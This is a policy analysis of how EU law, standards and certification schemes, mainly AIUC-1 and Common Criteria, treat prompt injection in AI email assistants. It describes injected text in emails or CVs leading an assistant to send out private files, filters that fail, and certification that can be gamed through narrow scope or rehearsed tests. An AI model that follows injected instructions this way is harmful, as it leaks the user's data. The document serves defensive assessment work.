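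The draft has headings on the acceptance of risk and on acceptance criteria for tests. According to its stated scope, it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. A criterion such as a maximum success rate for adaptive attacks, with a stated number of attempts, would settle much of what Article 15 leaves open. If the standard leaves providers to set their own criteria, it will have the same gap as AISI's procedure for evaluating safeguards, which sets no pass mark. Other headings cover the attacker's assumed knowledge, red-team testing and the events that trigger a new test, all of which affect how much can be concluded from a test result.

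Principle 3 in the introduction allows a provider to apply alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify the alternatives in its technical documentation. This is looser than the payment card rules, because Principle 3 does not itself require a similar level of defence or an assessor's approval. A provider would still have trouble justifying filters and logs as alternatives for any task that suits a fixed plan, as it would under the payment card rules.

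Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. This is sensible, but it means a company could fully meet the standard and still have no basis for claiming that attacks on its system will fail.

The draft may still change. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment until 15 July 2026. In June, the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and listed the standard as not harmonised. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was at the same stage. A published standard can give providers a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. For now, a provider can use prEN 18282 as a guide to the committee's intentions, but not as proof of compliance.

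### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

A rule in the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sounds much stricter. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, stresses that the requirement depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so even this rule does not guarantee a secure product.

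Whether the Act covers an email assistant depends partly on how users get it, so two assistants with the same model and the same weakness may face different rules. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's July 2026 guidance, under which the Act applies only if the manufacturer supplies software that users can operate on their own side, for example by installing it. An assistant that runs entirely on a vendor's servers and opens in a browser would usually fall outside the Act. When a vendor sells a mail program with an assistant in it, the Act can also cover the vendor's servers if the program needs them for one of its functions.

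For assistants that the Act covers, it is difficult to say whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a known exploitable vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. Prompt injection seems to fit both definitions, and vendors openly acknowledge it. On a literal reading, the Act could keep many assistants off the European market if they read mail from strangers and act on it.

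One objection is that prompt injection is a general weakness of language models, not a defect in a particular product. Slides published by HPI (2026), a German computer science institute, give an AI email assistant as an example under the heading "AI vulnerabilities are not bugs". The Act also calls for manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities through updates, which makes little sense for a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. The US-backed catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which Nolte and colleagues quote, defines a vulnerability as an *instance* of one or more weaknesses. By this definition, SQL injection is a type of weakness, and a web page that pastes a visitor's input into a database command has a vulnerability.

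However, this distinction does little to help manufacturers. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can send out private files is itself an instance of the weakness. EchoLeak received a severity score like any other vulnerability, and Microsoft fixed it even though the underlying model remained susceptible to injection.

It would make more sense to ask what an attacker can do with the whole product. If ordinary software stops injected text from causing harm, an adversary cannot effectively use the model's weakness, and the product has no exploitable vulnerability of this kind. If the only protections are training and a filter, an attacker with a working injection can use the weakness. On this interpretation, the Act would come close to requiring containment, though it would not require a model that resists every injection. An assistant that can only show summaries to its user would be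 much more likely to comply than one that can send mail.

No authority has confirmed this interpretation. Mayoral-Vilches calls the status of prompt injection under the Act "a real question" but sets it aside to examine how attackers use AI. Two law firms' accounts of the Commission's guidance, Orrick's and Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), report no answer. Even if the guidance did contain one, it would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

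The question already matters because the Act's reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must add detail within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of a fix. The duty covers products already in use. If susceptibility to prompt injection counts as a vulnerability, a vendor that learns of one successful attack on its installed assistant has 24 hours to report it. The deadline for the final report is harder to apply, because a new filter would stop some attacks without fixing the weakness.

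### Residual risk under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Commission's guidance gives manufacturers less freedom to accept risk than many companies are used to. Orrick reports that a manufacturer has to judge risks against a regulatory threshold, not by its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. It may sell the product only if it has sufficiently addressed the residual risks. If the available measures are not enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an email assistant, that could mean removing its ability to email outsiders.

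The guidance leaves some room for compensating measures when a complex system is difficult to modify, or when a requirement is incompatible with a product's nature or would undermine mandatory interoperability. The manufacturer then has to document the constraint, assess the risk, apply alternative or compensatory measures, and describe them in the technical documentation and user instructions. A vendor might argue that resistance to injected text is incompatible with the nature of a language model, but this argument too would be less convincing for tasks that suit a fixed plan.

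Manufacturers may also have some choice about when to repair an ordinary flaw. Freshfields explains that if a flaw turns up shortly before release, a manufacturer can weigh its severity, ease of exploitation and likely harm against reasons for delaying the repair briefly, such as a slightly later release that would fix other flaws too. Cost, commercial strategy and appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons on their own. This reasoning assumes that a repair is coming, but no cure for prompt injection exists.

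The word "known" also limits what the rule can achieve. Mayoral-Vilches, of the security company Alias Robotics, argues that a product can pass its assessment and, without changing, become easy to attack a week later. AI agents can now find a hidden flaw for roughly $100 per attempt. The rule is hard to apply to prompt injection because everyone knows the general method before release, but somebody may discover the wording that works against a particular model the day after. If only the specific wording counted as the vulnerability, a vendor could truthfully say on release day that it knew of none, and buyers would learn very little from that.

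### How the two Acts fit together

A product can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, for example if a vendor sells an installed program that scores job applicants. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act then treats the program as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only under three conditions. The program must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that Act prescribes, and the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

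Because of that last condition, a manufacturer cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act to avoid addressing attacks specific to AI. A declaration that covered passwords, encryption and software updates but omitted hidden instructions in CVs would hardly demonstrate resilience to attacks on the model. Accuracy and robustness to errors and faults remain separate requirements.

The arrangement does save some duplicate work. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, Jugel's presentation for the European AI Office, describes a single conformity assessment for products that contain AI, by default the one under the AI Act. Providers can also use a certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers that article's requirements.

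Neither Act yet has the standards that would make compliance easier to show. Cyberresilienceact.eu reported that, as of 27 July 2026, the Official Journal had not cited any harmonised standard for the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers therefore had no presumption of conformity and had to argue compliance from the text of the law.

### The ETSI baseline

Companies whose systems fall outside both Acts can follow a voluntary standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI, a European standards body best known for its work in telecommunications, published it as a technical specification (TS 104 223) in April 2025 and as a European Standard (EN 304 223) in December 2025. Its 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. In the standard, developers create or adapt the system, and operators deploy and maintain it. Requirements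 are marked "shall" and recommendations "should".

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | |
| Permissions | Grant only those the system needs, and assess their risk | |
| Human oversight | If it serves as a risk control, build and verify technical measures to support it | Make outputs easy for people to assess |
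| Testing | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent security testers |
| Model changes | Tell users before updating a model | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| Monitoring | Log the actions of the system and its users | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches |

ETSI cannot have intended the requirement to withstand attacks to be taken literally, because the same standard recognises that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. A literal reading would impose a duty of prevention that no language model could meet. The standard names indirect prompt injection as a risk in its introduction, but its provisions never mention it.

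Some measures that one might expect to be required are only recommended. An operator has to keep logs but does not have to analyse them, so it could comply without ever noticing an attack. A developer does not have to repeat its security tests after a major update, although the old results may be poor evidence of the new model's security.

The most useful rule for prompt injection requires developers to tell operators about threats that the developers cannot resolve, so that operators can include them in their threat models. Operators must then pass the information on to users. The message should describe the risk and its possible effects in detail and recommend what to do, so a general warning that no system is completely secure would fall well short.

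ETSI lets operators consider the cost of controls and their "corporate risk tolerance" when they decide how to treat a risk. According to the Commission's guidance, neither can justify leaving a known vulnerability unaddressed under the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that sells an installed email assistant could therefore follow the ETSI baseline and still break the law.

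## What does a security certificate for an AI system claim?

A company shopping for an email assistant may see a certificate long before it sees a test result, because vendors put badges on their websites and announce them to the press. In November, for example, Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that the accounting software company BlackLine called itself the first platform of its kind to earn AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. To interpret a certificate, a buyer needs to know what the assessor examined, which attacker the assessor considered, what counted as a pass and when the certificate expires.

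| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Attacker | What counts as a pass | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | How an organisation manages security or AI | Whoever appears in the organisation's own risk assessment | No serious departure from the standard | After three years, with a check every year |
| SOC 2 | The controls an organisation describes | No fixed attacker | An accountant's favourable opinion | No expiry date, but the report covers only a past date or period |
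| Common Criteria | One version of a product | Graded by ability | No attack within the chosen grade works | Normally after five years, and a changed version needs a new review |
| AIUC-1 | The agents the vendor names | Testers who simulate attacks | Required controls are in place and AIUC accepts the test results | After 12 months, or sooner if quarterly testing stops |

### Management systems

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its risks, decides how to treat each one, and compares its controls with the 93 listed in the standard's annex. It can leave out a control if it gives a reason. A certification body then audits whether the organisation follows this process. The people responsible for each risk have to approve whatever risk remains after treatment, but the standard sets no limit on its size, so a vendor could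 list prompt injection as a risk, accept it and still be certified.

ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to the management of AI. It defines how an organisation should govern AI, not how to build it (John, 2026, *Your AI Is Creating New Risks. Is Your Auditor Looking for Them?*). The certifier UL states in its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) that the audit does not certify any separate product, output or application. The vendor of an email assistant can therefore hold the certificate without anyone having tested the assistant by attacking it.

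Such a certificate is still useful evidence about the vendor. A company that reviews its risks on a schedule is more likely to notice that a new model has invalidated old test results. In the assurance case for the email assistant, the certificate would support the claim that the controls remain as tested, but it would add almost nothing to the claim that injected text cannot make the assistant send a file.

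### SOC 2 and the customer's share of the controls

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, though vendors often advertise it as a certificate. The accountant compares a company's controls with criteria published by the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The company describes its own system and chooses its own controls, so two vendors with very different protection can both receive favourable opinions.

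The report normally lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate. For the email assistant, these might include limiting file searches to one folder and closing the accounts of former employees. If a customer connects the assistant to the whole file server instead, the report is still accurate, but the customer can no longer rely on its conclusion.

A vendor can also leave a supplier's controls out of the audit, as long as the report discloses this. Many vendors rent their language model from another company, so the part most exposed to injection may be outside the audit's scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors who receive a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report to check whether it covered risks specific to AI, and a buyer should do the same.

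### Common Criteria and the security target

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Common Criteria comes closer than the other established schemes to a claim that a product resists attack.

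The vendor first writes a document called the security target. It identifies the exact product, version and configuration, and describes the threats the product must counter and the assumptions about where and how people will use it. It also lists the security functions the product must have. For some types of product, a government or user group has published a template, called a protection profile, which limits the vendor's freedom to choose easy requirements.

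Evaluators test the product only under the assumptions in its security target. If the security target for the email assistant assumed that everyone who can write to the inbox is trustworthy, the evaluation would not cover an injection sent by a stranger. The assistant could then earn a certificate that was useless for an ordinary office. A buyer who reads only the certificate would miss this assumption, but certification bodies publish the security targets of most certified products.

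Vulnerability analysis has five levels. At level 1, the evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether they can be exploited. From level 2 they also look for new weaknesses, and from level 3 they use the source code. The system must resist an attacker with "basic" potential at levels 1 and 2, "enhanced-basic" at level 3, "moderate" at level 4 and "high" at level 5.

The evaluators decide how capable an attacker has to be by adding up points for the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to it, and equipment. Someone attacking the email assistant could use public information, practise on their own copy, and work on an ordinary computer, so the last three factors would score zero. The table applies the scheme's standard point values to some imaginary attacks.

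| Attack on the assistant | Points for time | Points for expertise | Total | Result if the attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layman copies a published injection in a day | 0 | 0 | 0 | The product fails at every level |
| A proficient attacker finds an injection in three weeks | 4 | 3 | 7 | The product fails at every level |
| An expert finds one in two months | 7 | 6 | 13 | The product can pass levels 1 and 2 |
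| An expert finds one after more than six months | 19 | 6 | 25 | The product can pass every level |

A product can pass the scheme with residual vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that only an attacker with more ability than the chosen level covers could exploit. Stating the level is much more informative than saying the product has "layers of protection", because readers learn how capable an attacker the layers should stop.

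The EU's product certification scheme, EUCC, also uses Common Criteria. Its "substantial" certificates require vulnerability analysis at level 1 or 2, and its "high" certificates require at least level 3.

### A language model under Common Criteria

The points table shows one reason a language model would be hard to certify. An injection that took an expert two months to find scores 13, but if the expert publishes it, anyone can copy it and the score falls to zero. An ordinary product's rating can fall in the same way, but its vendor can usually repair the flaw, while the vendor of the email assistant may only be able to block the published wording.

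The security target would also need a precise requirement for the model, but nobody has an exact definition of an unwanted instruction. At the higher levels, evaluators trace the requirements through the design to the source code, which they cannot do with a model's weights. The certificate would apply to one version, but a provider may replace a hosted model several times a year.

A vendor could avoid most of these problems by evaluating the software around the model. The security target would treat the model as untrusted and require the mail program to reject any address the user had never written to, whatever the model output. Common Criteria has standard requirements for controlling information flow, which would suit this check or a system like CaMeL. The certificate would cover only what the software enforces, but it would remain valid when the provider changed the model.

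A vendor could also evaluate only the login system or the encryption and then advertise the assistant as certified. The security target would show this, so a buyer should read it before relying on the certificate.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, publishes AIUC-1, which was written for AI agents. In July 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported AIUC's launch as an insurance business. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and the current text of AIUC-1 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation.

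The standard has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Each lists controls that a vendor "should" have, "may" have, or both. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* puts the total at 130 controls, 65 of them mandatory. Limebear, who wrote it, works for ElevenLabs, a certified voice AI company. The requirements that apply to an agent depend on what it can do. The requirements below matter most for prompt injection.

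| Subject | The vendor should | The vendor may |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Have the agent attacked at least every quarter, for example by prompt injection, and assign someone to fix what the testers find | Combine this with other security tests |
| Detection | Watch for signs of injection, log them and review the detection rules every quarter | Flag likely attacks before the model reads them |
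| Input filter | Screen input with automated moderation tools | Measure the filter's accuracy and adjust it |
| Access | Restrict the agent to approved services and raise an alert when it tries to reach others | Run the agent's code in a sandbox |
| Tool calls | Allow only approved functions, check their parameters and cap how often the agent uses them | Require human approval of sensitive actions |
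| Output | Clean up answers before users see them, for example by blocking unsafe links | Look for more advanced attacks hidden in the output |
| Logs | Record inputs, processing steps and outputs | Record every tool call in full and make tampering evident |

This list suits the email assistant much better than a general security standard would. The rules on access, tool calls and output can limit the damage from an injection however the attacker words it. An outside tester must also attack the tool calls every quarter, which could reveal permitted actions that are dangerous in combination.

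But the text gives many of its specific measures only as examples. A vendor has to check the parameters of tool calls, but the check doesn't have to reject an unfamiliar email address. Two certified assistants could therefore differ in whether they block an email that sends the price list to a stranger.

AIUC-1 also requires fairly little human oversight. Human approval of tool calls is optional, and so is the requirement that users be able to pause or stop an agent. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that staff at financial institutions be able to pause or stop agents and that someone test whether this works. AIUC-1 does require companies to have a plan for security breaches, but a way to freeze the system is again only an example of what the plan might include.

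### What result is enough to pass?

AIUC-1's published requirements oblige a vendor to arrange tests, record the results and deal with the findings. They do not set a maximum attack success rate, such as 1% of injections, above which an agent fails.

The certification process centers on repairing weaknesses. In *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), a manager at the audit firm Schellman describes how AIUC first works with the vendor to find and close gaps. AIUC then attacks the agent, and an accredited auditor examines the evidence. *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from the audit firm Sensiba, adds that the vendor fixes vulnerabilities found in testing before certification. AIUC makes the final decision and issues the certificate.

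Fixing the flaws found in testing makes the agent safer, but it also makes the final test result weaker evidence of security unless the testers then try attacks that the developer has not seen. AIUC's quarterly tests can include such attacks if the testers change their methods.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If an agent passed 417 independent tests in a category without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.7%, and that bound would apply only to attacks like those tested. Limebear's article says that the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category, but it does not give the number of failures. A buyer would have to look for those results in the audit report.

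The number of tests can also overstate their variety. AIUC's library has more than 5,000 scenarios, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that many are versions of the same technique, such as one injection in several languages. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, also notes that AIUC has not published a procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test, so vendors do not know how long they would have to repair the agent, and buyers do not know whether anyone would tell them about a failure.

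In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends a more complete report than one might expect from the badge, covering the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs and residual risk. The institution using the agent would decide whether that risk was tolerable. This division of work is sensible, but it means that a buyer cannot conclude from a certificate that the remaining risk is acceptable.

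### Scope and renewal

An AIUC-1 certificate usually covers particular products, not everything the vendor sells. In Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent security executive objects that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit and has considerable freedom over which tools and data flows to include. Zeltser advises buyers to distrust a report that names only "the agent" without listing its tools and model versions.

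AIUC seems to agree about scope. It proposed to the Financial Stability Board that an assessment cover the complete system, including the instructions, tools, permissions and connected services, because testing the model alone cannot show that a deployment is under control. Sigman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. If they do, the vendor's freedom to choose what is assessed is less of a problem.

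Certification can also be specific to an industry. The audit software company Fieldguide says that its agents were certified under AIUC-1 for audit and advisory work, with tests that reflect the documents such agents handle. A certificate for a general chatbot would be weaker evidence for that work. Likewise, tests on a voice agent would provide little evidence about an email assistant that reads long messages from strangers.

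Some agents inherit much of their certification from the platform they run on. According to Limebear, companies that build on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests for its voice agent. Customers can reasonably share evidence for data storage or access control, because the platform operates those controls for all of them. But a customer may add a tool that nobody tested on the platform, and an agent's tools affect its exposure to injection more than most of the shared controls do. AIUC-1 makes it optional to document how security duties are divided between the platform and the customer, whereas SOC 2 reports normally list the customer's duties.

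The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. This schedule suits language models far better than the three-year cycle of the ISO standards. However, if the vendor switches to a new model between tests, AIUC-1 calls for formal approval and internal testing before release, but its published text does not call for a new outside test. Because new models can arrive within a quarter, an assistant could start and stop using one without any outsider having tested the assistant with that model.

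A draft requirement from HITRUST, a US body best known for certifying security in healthcare, would instead make organisations assess an AI system's security before deploying any new model, and otherwise at least once a year. This covers model changes, but organisations may do the assessment themselves, and new attack methods could go untested for up to a year. A stricter scheme could combine the two rules by requiring an outside test every quarter and after each model change.

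### Who pays the certifier?

The vendor chooses and pays its AIUC-1 auditor, so auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of a fast and easy audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports. He is more concerned that AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step.

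Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that gave them. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Underwriting Superintelligence*, whose host has invested in AIUC, they say that test results help insurers set prices while there is little data on past losses. They expect insurers to pay for the damage if the standard is too lax, and to find no buyers if it is too strict.

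The reply is weaker than it appears. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner such as Beazley provides the insurance and pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the losses. AIUC therefore has some reason to avoid bad risks, but less than a company that pays the claims itself. If a certified vendor buys no insurance, AIUC loses no money when the vendor's agent leaks a file.

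Insurance also gives insurers a reason to measure risk accurately, but not necessarily to reduce it. An insurer can profitably cover a dangerous agent if the premium is high enough or the policy excludes the worst losses. Public data on claims would protect buyers best, because anyone could then see whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

There is a similar debate about the largest AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals to let developers choose and pay licensed private certifiers. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at risk. By that reasoning, Beazley has a stronger incentive than AIUC to examine an agent closely.

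AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". Like layered defences, certification is subject to common-cause failure. If AIUC's testers overlook a kind of attack, every certified agent may be open to it.

The scheme is gaining support from established institutions. In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint service (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Buyers may find it convenient to get evidence about the company and the agent together. The partnership does not remove the conflict of interest over payment, since companies also choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors.

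### How a scheme's rules shape what vendors do

A vendor that wants a certificate will concentrate on whatever the assessor checks. With a checklist, that can mean having a control whether or not it works well. Under AIUC-1, vendors are expected to filter input, but measuring the filter's error rate is optional, so a filter that misses half of all injections could satisfy the requirement. The quarterly attacks guard against this because a weak filter should produce bad test results, but without a pass mark, it is unclear how bad the results would have to be to fail.

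Another HITRUST draft relies even more on paperwork. It requires developers to evaluate, at least every six months, whether their models need extra protection, such as adversarial training or randomised smoothing, against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data. They must document the evaluation and carry out whatever measures they consider necessary. A developer that always concluded it needed nothing more could comply unless an assessor challenged its reasoning.

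MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has published a draft jailbreak benchmark that measures how often a system behaves acceptably with and without an attack. It reports the difference as the "resilience gap". A system that behaves acceptably 99% of the time normally and 90% under attack would have a gap of 9 percentage points. A system with rates of 80% and 78% would have a gap of only 2 points, although it behaves worse in both conditions. A buyer therefore needs the underlying rates as well as the gap.

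The benchmark also uses publicly known attacks, which are a reasonable minimum because a system that fails them can be attacked by anyone who can search the web. But developers can train on them, and the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke show that a good score on known attacks can mean little. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* advertises an open-source kit of 209 security tests that vendors can already use to practise for AIUC-1. This practice will remove real flaws, but if the official tests are similar, it will improve the test results more than the security.

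The easiest way to obtain an impressive certificate is to narrow its scope. The vendor of the email assistant could submit a version that only summarises mail, pass easily, and sell the ability to send mail as an add-on. The certificate would be accurate but would not cover the risky tool. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a certified customer service agent, advises buyers to ask for the full report because the badge does not show which product, version of the standard or test results it refers to.

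Such details may become harder to find in public because of an AIUC-1 requirement that vendors limit what they publish about their systems' configuration and performance, so as not to help attackers. Vendors have good reason to keep filter settings secret, but buyers need to know the share of injections that succeed, and attackers gain little from it. A vendor that does not want to publish this figure can still give it to customers in confidence.

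### "Certified against prompt injection"

People involved in the AIUC-1 scheme describe its certificate in very different terms. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that it helps demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment", though BSI itself audits only the operational controls. *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, says the certificate shows that an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has implemented and tested its controls. One of AIUC's founders promises "technical proof and financial protection" in an announcement by the certifier LRQA.

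AIUC was more careful when it told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured an agent properly. Fin likewise tells buyers that AIUC-1 is not a blanket guarantee. These descriptions fit the published requirements much better than "technical proof" does.

A vendor could support only a narrower claim than "certified against prompt injection." The dates and versions in the table are illustrative.

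| Certificate | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | "We have an audited process for managing information security risks. It covers prompt injection if our risk assessment does." |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "We have an audited process for managing AI. The auditor did not certify the assistant." |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | "From January to June 2026, the controls we described worked, provided that customers operated theirs." |
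| Common Criteria, vulnerability analysis at level 2 | "Evaluators found no way for an attacker with basic potential to defeat version 2.3 under the conditions in our security target." |
| AIUC-1 | "An auditor found the required controls in place for this agent. Outside testers attack it every quarter, and our report gives the results." |

Only the Common Criteria claim specifies the level of attacker capability the product should withstand. The AIUC-1 claim is the most relevant to a language model, and it would be much stronger if it included the number of attempts and successes and whether the testers knew the defences. None of the five claims would justify telling a customer that hidden text in an email cannot take over the assistant.

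A count of tests cannot show whether certified agents suffer fewer successful attacks. In their podcast interview, AIUC's founders said that insurers had little data on losses from AI, partly because companies absorb many small losses without reporting them. AIUC has since proposed that financial institutions record incidents and near misses in a common format, including which control prevented or limited the loss. Researchers could use such records to compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones. However, careful vendors are probably more likely to seek a certificate, so fewer losses among certified agents would not alone prove that certification had prevented losses.
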